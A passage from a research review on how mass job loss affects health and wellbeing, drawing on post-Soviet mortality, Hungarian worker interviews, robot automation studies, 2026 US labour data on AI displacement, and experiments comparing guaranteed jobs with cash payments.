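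Comparing Hungary with Russia can't settle the question, because Russia also had a larger fall in incomes, worse inflation and more binge drinking. Hungary's policies also didn't fully prevent a crisis. Between 1989 and 1995, total employment fell by 22% in Hungary, 12% in Poland and 1% in the Czech Republic, and men's life expectancy fell only in Hungary. Among those three countries, greater job losses went with worse health. Russia is the exception. It lost fewer jobs than Hungary but had far more deaths, and it is also where wages, benefits and public administration broke down most completely.

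### The case for cheap alcohol

Both sides in this debate accept that alcohol killed a great many men. Some Russian men went on long drinking bouts, known as *zapoi*, during which they withdrew from normal life, and some drank products not meant for drinking, such as eau de cologne. The two sides disagree about why drinking increased. If it increased because vodka became cheap, the economic collapse may have caused fewer deaths than it seems to have.

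In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev launched a campaign against alcohol. The state cut production, restricted sales and raised prices by 25% in the first year. Consumption fell by about a quarter between 1984 and 1987, and male deaths from circulatory disease fell by 9%, according to the review *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality*. After the campaign ended, consumption rose about 36% by 1993.

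Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis*, argue that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the deaths that others blame on the transition to capitalism. The campaign kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few more years, and when alcohol became easy to get again, death rates returned to their earlier path. They find that deaths later rose more in regions where drinking and deaths had fallen most during the campaign, a pattern that a general economic collapse would not obviously produce.

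The timing also fits. In *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020) used deaths from acute alcohol poisoning to measure harmful drinking each year. Such poisonings cause less than 2% of deaths, so they can't change life expectancy much by themselves. But between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in male life expectancy were almost exactly the inverse of changes in poisoning deaths, with a correlation of −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

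Others, such as the sociologist William Cockerham, put more weight on long-standing habits. In his account, Soviet working-class men already drank heavily and paid little attention to their health, the state had done little to discourage either, and the 1990s made the problem worse.

The correlation with poisonings shows how closely deaths followed drinking, but it doesn't explain why people drank. Danilova and colleagues describe how state controls on alcohol disappeared almost overnight and kiosks selling cheap spirits opened across Russian cities. This happened amid a social collapse in which people were losing their jobs, going unpaid and watching inflation destroy their savings. The researchers attribute the rise in harmful drinking to both the stress and uncertainty of these years and the new supply of alcohol.

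Scheiring and colleagues give several arguments against the alcohol account. Hungary also had a mortality crisis, though it had no Gorbachev campaign. The Soviet republics all went through the same campaign, but the rise in deaths varied greatly between them. When vodka became more expensive, Russians made more alcohol at home, so price had little effect on their total drinking. The Hungarian data also count against inherited habits as the explanation, since men in towns that had been more industrial in 1989 were less likely to die over the next six years.

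Scheiring and colleagues' direct test of alcohol prices is less persuasive. In the Russian data, higher prices went with slightly more drinking, which they take as evidence against the cheap-vodka theory. But heavy demand can also push prices up. The price and consumption figures were regional averages, and Danilova and colleagues point out that official consumption figures leave out illegal and home-brewed alcohol.

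The same data give a rough estimate of how much drinking contributed to the link between job loss and death. Each 1% fall in industrial employment went with an extra 0.013 litres of pure alcohol per person a year, and each extra litre went with about 10.7 more deaths per 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 0.14 deaths per 100,000, roughly a quarter of the 0.5 that went with each 1% fall overall. The true share could be larger because the statistics missed a lot of alcohol. Still, the estimate suggests that lost factory jobs also did harm in other ways.

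Most plausibly, the end of the anti-alcohol campaign made the crisis in Russia much deadlier, and economic collapse gave people more reason to drink. Cheap vodka does not easily explain what happened in Hungary, or why Russian towns under the same national alcohol policy differed. But much of the gap between Russia and Hungary may come from alcohol rather than from unemployment benefits or the pace of reform, so the comparison is weaker evidence that good social policy helped than it appears in the table.

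### What Hungarian workers remembered

Interviews can show what people thought they had lost, which statistics on towns can't. Scheiring and King analysed 82 life-history interviews their team carried out in 2016 and 2017 in four Hungarian industrial towns: Ajka, Dunaújváros, Salgótarján and Szerencs. Most of the interviewees had been skilled or semi-skilled manual workers, and about half had been unemployed at some point since 1989.

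Interviewees talked more about their relationships with other people than about hunger. Thirty-four had good memories of the community around the old firms, where colleagues helped one another build houses and went on holiday together. Only ten said they had been severely poor themselves, though 35 mentioned inflation or debts. Most who described losing a job talked mainly about shame and stress. One woman stopped seeing her friends because she didn't want to embarrass them by asking for help. A security guard at the Salgótarján steelworks recalled that four of the men dismissed there had hanged themselves.

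Much of this supports Jahoda, since the interviewees missed company, status and a shared purpose. They also missed things that a new job did not bring back. A telecommunications worker whose department closed found another job, but it meant long drives and irregular meals, and he missed eating with his old colleagues. Szerencs had been known for its sugar and chocolate. After Nestlé moved chocolate production away, a bank clerk complained that the company had left the town only dog food. When the sugar factory closed, a foreman there felt as if someone had "cut my neck artery". This kind of local pride is close to what Scripter means by meaning that does not transfer.

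People who kept their jobs also suffered. The same foreman described workers turning against each other, each hoping that another family would be hit by the next dismissal. One woman's husband kept his job but began drinking more heavily as he watched friends being fired, and the marriage ended. These stories suggest how death rates could differ between Russian towns with the same share of men out of work, but they come from another country and can't show that the same thing happened in Russia.

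The interviews don't resolve the alcohol dispute. Six people described drinking as a way to cope with stress, six mentioned the drinking culture of the socialist years, and twelve said they had access to home-made spirits or wine.

They also provide little evidence that losing the company clinic did much harm. Twenty-eight people mentioned company housing and 26 mentioned holidays, but only four mentioned the factory doctor. The number of doctors in a town did not measurably change the link between job loss and death in either country. If the loss of company services shortened lives, it probably did so more through insecurity, extra costs and more unpaid work at home than through worse medical care.

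The interviewees were recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and some probably remember life under communism as better than it was. The researchers found many of them through personal contacts and did not include people who had moved away and done well elsewhere. But the interviewees had more education and social contacts than the average Hungarian, so the sample may understate how badly others fared. The counts show which subjects came up in conversation, not how common each experience was in the towns.

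### Pace and services in an AI transition

If this view is right, counting the jobs that AI removes will not fully measure the harm. Death rates differed between the Russian towns even though recorded unemployment was the same. In an AI transition, pay, hours and job security could likewise worsen for people who remain employed, and the unemployment rate would not reflect this. Governments would also need to track unpaid wages, household debt and mortality.

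Azarova and colleagues studied how fast firms changed owners, not how fast jobs disappeared. Hungary lost its factory jobs faster than Russia did but had a much smaller rise in deaths. Rapid job loss is therefore probably most dangerous when the institutions that could soften it are also failing. Slowing the adoption of AI would give governments time to prepare, but benefits and public services that are already in place might protect people even if the change is fast.

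Some rich countries are also vulnerable because they tie services to jobs, most obviously health insurance in the United States. Even where the state provides health care, taxes on wages help pay for it. If AI displaced workers broadly, that revenue would shrink as more people needed help, leaving too little money for services, as happened when Russian town councils inherited clinics and nurseries. Governments could avoid this by separating insurance from employment and taxing profits or the owners of AI, if they did so before wages fell.

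The post-Soviet evidence supports protecting people's security in general more than it supports preserving any one service. It doesn't show that Hungary's benefits would be enough for a country that lost half its jobs across all sectors. Hungary's most generous payments lasted only six months, and the economy paying for them still had about three-quarters of its earlier jobs.

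## The view that these regions are a poor guide to AI

Sceptics argue that post-communist towns, post-war Bosnia and old coalfields are a poor guide to AI. One reason they give is that Hungary had to pay for its unemployment benefits and early pensions out of a shrinking economy, whereas a country that automated its offices would have fewer jobs but at least as much output as before. They also argue that AI mostly threatens office workers in prosperous cities, that war and political collapse did much of the damage people blame on joblessness, and that new technologies have so far created jobs as well as destroying them.

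### Who would get the money

When a Hungarian steelworks closed, its workers lost their wages and the country also lost the steel. But an insurer that replaces 40 of its 100 claims handlers with AI still handles every claim. The money that paid the 40 salaries goes to the AI supplier as fees, to shareholders as profit, to customers as lower premiums, or to the government as tax. In principle, the people who gain could compensate the 40 in full and still be better off, whereas Russia in 1992 had no such surplus to share.

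But those who gain from AI may not share their gains. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a study in which AI assistance helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour. An employer can use a gain like that to raise wages, shorten hours, serve more customers or cut staff. Marciniak argues that the outcome depends on competition between firms, ownership of the AI, workers' bargaining power and taxes. He warns that without policies to spread the gains, output could rise while workers' share of income fell. Widespread job loss would weaken workers' bargaining power, because more people would compete for each remaining job.

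American hourly wages rose by 3% over the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7%, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. An average hour's pay therefore bought less than it had a year earlier, though AI need not be the cause.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, tries to isolate AI's part in this. It compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use the AI model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. The study estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. It found no effect on employment. If these estimates are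 right, employers kept some of AI's gains without cutting jobs, and the people who lost out were not mainly well-paid professionals.

Governments could tax the gains from AI and pass them on, but only if they have the power to tax them. Brookings, an American think tank, found that early AI development was concentrated in a few cities, including San Francisco, San Jose, Seattle and Boston. A country that bought its AI from abroad could lose wages and income tax while most of the profits went elsewhere. It would then look more like a deindustrialised region than a rich automated economy.

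Existing funds are also tiny. The European Union's fund for displaced workers has a budget of €35 million a year, according to Social Europe's *AI's Impact on Europe's Job Market* (2025). That is enough to give 3,500 people €10,000 each.

The income argument is therefore strong against comparisons with Russia or Bosnia, where there was little to redistribute, but much weaker against comparisons with the coal regions. Britain, Germany and the United States all grew richer while their coalfields declined, yet some of those coalfields have lasting losses.

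### Where the exposed jobs are

Researchers call a job "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses a common measure of exposure. A task counts fully if an AI model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. High exposure does not mean a job will disappear, since a worker who finishes tasks in half the time may become more valuable to the employer.

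The think tank AEI, citing a Brookings map, reports that exposure to AI in the United States is highest in the big cities of the East and West coasts and in the urban areas between them, because most office workers live there. This is nearly the reverse of the geography of coal. A dismissed analyst in Boston often has a degree and some savings, and can apply to thousands of other employers. No single enterprise runs the city's clinics and nurseries, so they would not close if one firm failed.

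Big cities have been hit by automation before. According to Brookings, Detroit, with its car factories, and New York, with its clerical workers, saw some of the largest increases in low-skill service jobs as computers spread. Raleigh, a North Carolina city with universities and hospitals, had a milder transition. In New York, routine office work gave way to other jobs, many of them badly paid. This harm was much less severe than what happened in a coalfield or a Russian factory town, which supports the sceptics' view that displacement would be partial.

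Broad displacement would be different because workers could no longer escape it by moving away. When the steel mills closed in Youngstown, Ohio, families left to find work elsewhere. William Lawson, a local historian, recalls in Labor History in 2:00's *September 19- The End of My Sweet Jennie* that many childhood classmates had gone by the end of high school. A steelworker could move for work because mills in other places were still hiring. If an AI system can do a paralegal's work in Boston, it can also do it in Seattle, so the paralegal would have to change occupation as well as city. Many people would then compete for the jobs that AI had not reached, which would push down pay in those jobs too.

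A varied city economy also offers less protection than it seems to. Cleaners, cooks and taxi drivers in a financial district have low exposure to AI, but their jobs depend on office workers' spending.

### War, collapse and the case of Youngstown

Bosnia's joblessness followed a war, and Russia's coincided with cheap alcohol and unpaid wages. Nobody can fully separate the effects of job loss from those of these other problems, so the most extreme harms, above all Russia's wave of deaths, are a poor guide to what AI-driven job loss would do in a stable country.

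However, this objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. The Danish men who died after plant closures lived in a rich country at peace, and Kosovo had mass unemployment before its war.

Jick and Usher (2026), in *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, use another American example to argue the opposite of what the sceptics claim. On 19 September 1977, Youngstown Sheet & Tube announced a closure that put more than 4,000 people out of work. Three more big steel closures followed by 1985, and by the early 1990s the city's steel industry had shrunk from 40,000 jobs to 1,000. Jick and Usher call Youngstown a symbol of "what can happen when America stands idly by" while markets impose abrupt change on communities. Youngstown had not suffered a war or the collapse of a state, and the country around it was rich enough to help.

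They blame the damage on the lack of a response as much as on the closures. If they are right, a government that acted early could avoid much of it. Youngstown also depended on a single industry, unlike most cities with high AI exposure. The closest modern equivalent would be a smaller town that depends on call centres or insurance claims processing.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI because they took over people's work in rich, peaceful countries while output kept growing. If joblessness harmed people only when it came with poverty or state failure, robots should have done little harm.

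O'Brien and colleagues (2022) compared deaths in US areas with more and less exposure to robots between 1993 and 2007. Areas with declining factories might have had rising death rates anyway, so the researchers relied on differences in automation that local conditions did not cause. They found that automation raised mortality among men and women aged 45 to 54. Overdoses and suicides contributed to the increase, although the pattern varied with age and sex.

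The harm in Germany reached people who still had jobs. Abeliansky and colleagues (2024) linked survey data on workers' mental health to the number of robots in their industries, and found that mental health was worse where robot use had grown. Fear of losing the job is a likely reason. Hungarian workers described the same fear as they watched colleagues being dismissed, so this fear can arise without an economic collapse.

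Bekhtiar (2025) found that robots in Austria led people to move away from the affected areas. Leaving was probably better for them than staying without work, but it can still hurt the places they left, which lose customers, taxpayers and young families.

The robot studies weaken the claim that these regions suffered only because they were poor or at war, but they don't predict harm on a Russian scale. Robots also replaced mostly manual workers in manufacturing areas, so the results may not apply to office workers in large cities. The American deaths occurred in a country with a thin safety net and easy access to opioids, both of which probably made job loss more dangerous there than it would be in Austria or Germany.

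### Will there be new jobs?

Earlier machines destroyed particular jobs without leaving most people out of work. When a machine makes a product cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and someone has to supply what they buy. New technology also creates new tasks. American manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI, and construction added 8,000. Meng and Chen cite research finding that firms adopting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

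Economists have also raised false alarms. Before ChatGPT existed, Laura Tyson, a former adviser to President Clinton, warned in MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that technology might for the first time "on net reduce the demand for human workers". The American unemployment rate in November 2026 was 4.0%.

The reply is that people displaced by earlier machines moved to tasks that machines could not do. A tractor could plough a field but could not keep accounts or teach children. AI can do a much wider range of work and may be able to do many of the new tasks as soon as they appear. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

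For Meng and Chen's paper on young workers' jobs, the AI tools Claude Code and Codex did tasks typical of a junior researcher. They drafted text, wrote the analysis code and searched the literature.

The historical record is good evidence that partial displacement would create other work, though not necessarily in the same town or in time to help the people who lost their jobs. It is much weaker evidence that new work would follow near-total displacement, because no earlier technology could do most of what an educated person does at a desk. Some work will probably remain because people prefer a human, the law requires one, or AI is still expensive or clumsy at physical tasks, but no one knows how many jobs that would support.

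### American employment in late 2026

The United States did not have mass joblessness at the end of 2026, but its unemployment rate was low partly because people had left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" on the grounds that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. The decline in the labour force could also reflect retirements, lower immigration or people giving up the search, and the unemployment rate doesn't show which.

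Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that 59.3% of people in the United States are in work by a broader official measure. This figure should not be compared with Kosovo's employment rate of 38.6%, because only the American measure includes pensioners.

#### Announced layoffs

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers had cited AI for 121,401 cuts by the end of October, as Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. In November they cited it for 28% of 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The eleven-month total is therefore around 142,000, a fifth of all announced cuts. But roughly 165 million people work in the United States, so employers have blamed AI for the loss of fewer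 than one job in a thousand.

Job cuts for all reasons were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, but more than half of the drop came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts the year before. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than in 2025, and insurers more than doubled theirs (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). California has about 12% of the country's people, and its employers accounted for 20% of the year's cuts. That fits the map of exposure to AI, but Ohio had the most cuts in November.

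Employers' explanations for layoffs are not reliable. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, suggests in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear* that some are spin, because investors like to hear that a company is using AI. Other companies cut staff in one department to pay for AI projects in another, without automating any of the dismissed workers' tasks. Both practices inflate the count of layoffs attributed to AI.

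The total can also be too low, because a company can cut jobs without announcing a layoff by not replacing people who leave. Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and a large company could make much of a cut like that over four years through retirements and resignations. This would reduce the number of jobs while leaving few displaced workers to count.

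#### Young people in exposed jobs

Slower hiring should affect young people first, and the best evidence of an AI effect concerns them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

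The gap has widened since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. In their November version, they found a 16% relative decline after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

Meng and Chen found the same pattern in public statistics, but they also found it long before generative AI. They compared employment in exposed and other industries for workers aged 22 to 24, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, the young group's relative employment in exposed industries fell by about 16%. It fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the recession of 2008–09.

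This seriously challenges the claim that the recent gap proves an AI effect. But the recent decline happened without a recession, and this time older workers' employment in exposed industries held up. Meng and Chen's second data source also showed a decline of about 12%, but the decline shrank to 2% when they gave every occupation and state equal weight.

High interest rates, which discourage firms from hiring, are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that interest rates don't explain why this hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as an explanation. They also cite a Danish study that found no decline in early-career employment linked to firms' adoption of AI, and a French study that found exposed young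 workers were less likely to be hired but also less likely to have their contracts ended.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers and found no spike. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. These results are compatible with a shortage of jobs exposed to AI, because a graduate who can't become a programmer may take work in a shop or a hospital.

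The studies disagree about whether AI is affecting pay or jobs. The 2025 payroll study found that employers adjusted employment more than pay, while Edlich and Slok found lower wage growth and no effect on employment. The two studies used different data, and the wage study did not focus on young workers, so both could be partly right. Neither finding is settled yet.

If AI displacement begins with reduced hiring, plant-closure studies will be a poor guide to its early stages, because nobody loses a job and there is no sudden shock to health or income. The harm would fall on people who never enter the career they trained for and have no former workplace to miss. The closest parallel is with young people in places such as Kosovo, who often struggle to get a first job.

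#### What quiet figures can't show

Cameron also describes a forecast by Goldman Sachs economists, who find that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has yet to arrive. They expect nearly full employment to continue through 2027, with little hiring and few dismissals, and they expect AI displacement to have a larger effect in later years. They add that the full effect may not show until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply, especially after productivity booms, and did not recover.

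A company may keep workers for years after learning it could manage without them, because dismissals are costly and business is good. If orders then fall, many companies could cut those jobs in the same few months. Slow adoption of AI could therefore still end in sudden job loss, at a time when tax revenue was also falling.

The modest effects so far are evidence about how companies use AI, not about what it can do. Firms need time to reorganise work, check results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The payroll records end in June 2026, and the models released since then are more capable. Politics may also slow adoption. The economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, whom Cameron cites, contrast a "runaway scenario" of widespread displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects manageable. The employment data up to December 2026 cannot show which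 scenario is more likely.

### How the places differ from the AI scenarios

The sceptics' case is strongest for partial displacement, which would probably be less concentrated in particular towns than coal job losses were. Under broad displacement, people would have as few places to move to as in post-communist Europe, but total output would not collapse. Under near-total displacement, people's incomes would depend almost entirely on who owned or taxed the AI. The table's AI entries are judgements about what each scenario would involve, not forecasts.

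| | Speed of job loss | Spread | Income | Exit routes | Public finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-Soviet industrial towns** | A few years | Industrial towns across whole countries | Fell nationally; many Russian wages went unpaid | Few jobs elsewhere; early retirement in Hungary | Under strain in Hungary; close to breakdown in Russia |
| **Bosnia and Kosovo** | Sharp losses around the wars, then decades of low employment | Most of the country | Low, with little to redistribute | Emigration to richer countries | Weak |
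| **Coal regions** | Decades overall, but sudden when a pit closed | Particular towns and valleys | Country grew richer while many coal towns fell behind | Jobs in other regions; sickness benefits and early retirement | National taxpayers could support the region |
| **Partial AI displacement** | Gradual, but faster in a recession | Particular occupations, mostly in large cities | Economy grows; displaced workers may earn less | Other employers and occupations | Largely intact |
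| **Broad AI displacement** | Possibly a few years | Whole countries, several at once | Output holds up or grows; income from wages falls | Few, because the same jobs are exposed everywhere | Wage taxes fall as more people need support |
| **Near-total AI displacement** | Unknown | Almost everyone who works | Potentially high, but dependent on how owners and governments share it | None through paid work | Sound only if governments can tax AI profits or own part of the AI |

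## Whether money or a guaranteed job can replace lost work

Fryer and Jahoda disagree about whether a good income would be enough for people who lost their jobs to AI. Most studies of unemployment can't settle this, because people lose their wages and their work at the same time. A few offer better evidence, either by following people whose standing changes while their income barely does, or by giving some people a job and others the same amount of cash.

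### Status without a job

When long-term unemployed people retire, they still have no job and their days change little, but nobody expects them to work any more. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used this change to look for an effect of status. It drew on a German survey that interviews the same people every year, using 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring and 2,108 who had worked until they retired. All were at least 50 and did not intend to work again.

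When unemployed people retired, their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while that of people who retired from a job stayed at 7.2. The unemployed group's household income also rose by 6.2%, but the gain in life satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for changes in income and health. For comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*.

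Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to escaping the work norm, the shared expectation that an able-bodied adult should have a job. The gain was clearest among men, who are probably under more pressure to earn. They report in a later summary that it was also larger among people who had not chosen when to retire, which makes it less likely that people simply retired when their lives were already improving. Chan and colleagues found that people forced to retire usually do badly, but most of those people presumably had jobs before they retired.

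Fryer's supporters can reasonably reply that a pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit. In 2012, 51.3% of unemployed people in the same German survey had "great worries" about their finances, compared with 17.3% of people in work, according to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*. A pension for life could relieve much of that worry without raising anyone's income. Retirement also ends the job search, and people who had been looking for work seem to have gained more from retiring.

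The study therefore can't separate status from security, but it does suggest that empty days are not the main problem.

### The same pay with and without work

The cleanest comparison of work and money comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. About 780,000 Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, fled there in 2017, and they cannot legally hold formal jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, each with five participants, to one of three groups for eight weeks.

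- **Work (83 blocks).** Participants earned 150 taka ($1.77) a day, on about three days a week. Four times a day they walked around their block and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.
- **Cash (33 blocks).** Participants received 450 taka a week, the same as the average worker, for answering a five-minute survey.
- **Control (33 blocks).** Participants received 50 taka a week for the same survey.

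Work improved mental health far more than cash did. On an index that combines depression, stress, life satisfaction and four similar measures, the work group finished 0.21 points above the control group, while the cash group finished only 0.06 points above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Depression fell among workers by nearly as much as the gap in depression, before the experiment, between refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. Cash did raise life satisfaction.

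After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including no pay. About 70% were willing to work unpaid. Some 55% preferred unpaid work even to receiving 200 taka ($2.50) for answering a short survey, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 66%.

The best-supported explanation Hussam and colleagues found is that workers felt more valuable to their families. Men who received only cash rated their own value to the family lower than before and became slightly more depressed, while women benefited modestly from both cash and work.

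Several of the other benefits Jahoda attributed to work seemed to matter little. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days, to add structure, had no effect. Workers also had few extra conversations, and their days were much like those of the cash group. But having the title of worker was not enough, because people's wellbeing declined with each day after they last worked.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that an equal amount of money does not replace a job. It doesn't fully test Fryer's argument, because eight weeks of cash can't give a refugee a secure future. Every group remained very poor, and the job was light and part-time, with no harsh bosses. Six weeks after the job ended, former workers still reported less stress and greater wellbeing than the control group, but nobody knows whether years of such work would keep helping.

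### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after the Marienthal study, Austria's public employment service started a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024 and was open to residents who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner, who had helped design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

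Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took ordinary jobs, often with a wage subsidy, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. They earned at least the minimum wage under Austria's collective agreements, around €1,500 a month. A 60-year-old man who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years began documenting the history of Marienthal with the local museum. People could refuse the job and keep their benefits, but nobody who received an offer after the training turned it down.

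Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the first group had started work and the second was just beginning its training. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the programme had made no difference.

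| Outcome | First group | Second group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | below 0.001 |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Structured day | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Wellbeing in the past two weeks | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

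Only 43 people answered most of these questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Anxiety and depression hardly differed between the groups. The effects of having a job may be about twice as large as the table shows, because the first group had been employed for only about half the days since October.

Kasy and Lehner combine the six rows from financial strain to structured day into one index and see its rise as confirming Jahoda's theory. But financial strain alone accounts for almost a third of that rise. The structured day, whose loss was striking in 1931, improved least.

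The programme also can't show whether the job or the money produced the benefits, because participants' income rose by 44%. Kasy and Lehner acknowledge that they had no comparison group receiving the same income without a job, but they argue that an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain such large effects. That argument is not very convincing, because participants had been living on €888 a month.

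A second comparison used 71 long-term unemployed people in three similar towns without the programme. In February 2021, people in Gramatneusiedl who were still in training rated their social standing at 0.61, the same as those already in work, compared with 0.50 in the other towns. The prospect of a job may therefore have restored some of their status before they started work.

A year later, participants still scored higher than people in the other towns on social standing and the combined index. However, only about a third of the people contacted in those towns responded. The last survey was in February 2022, so it can't show how participants felt when the guarantee ended two years later.

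The guarantee was fairly cheap because the state was already supporting these people. According to a presentation at the Arlt Symposium, the planned cost was just under €30,000 per participant a year. But over the whole programme, spending on benefits and employment schemes averaged €1,092 a month for each person eligible at the start, only 28% more than the €850 in the comparison towns. Spending was higher at first and fell as more participants found ordinary jobs. Over three and a half years, they averaged 198 days in unsubsidised jobs, compared with 169 in the comparison towns.

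Those savings depended on an economy that still had vacancies. The programme also served only 112 eligible people in an area with about 4,000 workers. At the planned cost per person, guaranteed jobs for a million people would cost nearly €30 billion a year before any savings on benefits.

### Cash for people who could still work

The research organisation OpenResearch ran a much larger test of cash in the United States, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month. OpenAI funded $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman has often argued that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

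Recipients' wellbeing was higher than the comparison group's in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Recipients also worked somewhat less. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group, or around 18 cents for each extra dollar they received. The researchers found no sign that recipients used the extra time for other productive activities, and the payments had no significant effect on how many completed degrees.

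The fading gain suggests that a modest payment doesn't make people lastingly happier. But the trial is weak evidence on whether money can replace lost work, because 58% of participants had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence on employment programmes. The others were out of work for many different reasons. Recipients also knew the money would stop after three years, so they couldn't safely plan a life around it. A permanent income large enough to live on might have more lasting effects, though people could get used to that too.

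Most lottery winners keep working, even though the money is theirs permanently. Chan and colleagues stress that this holds even for large prizes, but their figures suggest that very large ones lead people to stop. In one American study, the average prize was $7.2 million, while the average among winners who kept working was $5.2 million. If the share who kept working was similar to that in the other studies, those who quit must have won roughly $20 million on average, though a few enormous jackpots could explain that figure.

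Lottery winners were more likely to keep working if their jobs were rewarding or central to how they saw themselves. This suggests that many people would miss their work even if they were rich. But lottery winners who stop working do so by choice and can describe it as early retirement. People who lose their jobs to an AI system don't have that choice, even if they receive generous payments.

### Jobs that governments create

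A government could also share the wealth from AI by giving people public jobs. The Gulf states did this with their oil wealth. In 2001, most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Young Gulf citizens have often preferred to wait unemployed for a government job rather than take a private one.

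So jobs can carry high status even when a government creates them partly to distribute money. But these jobs also brought better pay, more security and lighter workloads, any of which could explain the higher satisfaction. Because the comparison is with private employees, it doesn't show whether people were more satisfied than they would have been with the same money and no job. The jobs also depended on oil revenue, and guaranteed employment became less common after the oil price crashed in 2014. A country that paid for public jobs by taxing AI companies would face a similar risk if that tax revenue fell.

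Work relief in rich countries has also had some good results. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on conservation projects during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. It also made them taller, which suggests that some of the benefit came from better food. IZA World of Labor reports that Germany's One-Euro-Jobs scheme for people on benefits was associated with higher life satisfaction.

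None of these jobs was obviously pointless. The refugees were told that their records would help aid organisations plan services, and the Marienthal enterprise sold its work to customers. Sociologists from the University of Vienna interviewed the Marienthal participants and concluded that the benefits depended on purposeful work that suited each person's health and circumstances.

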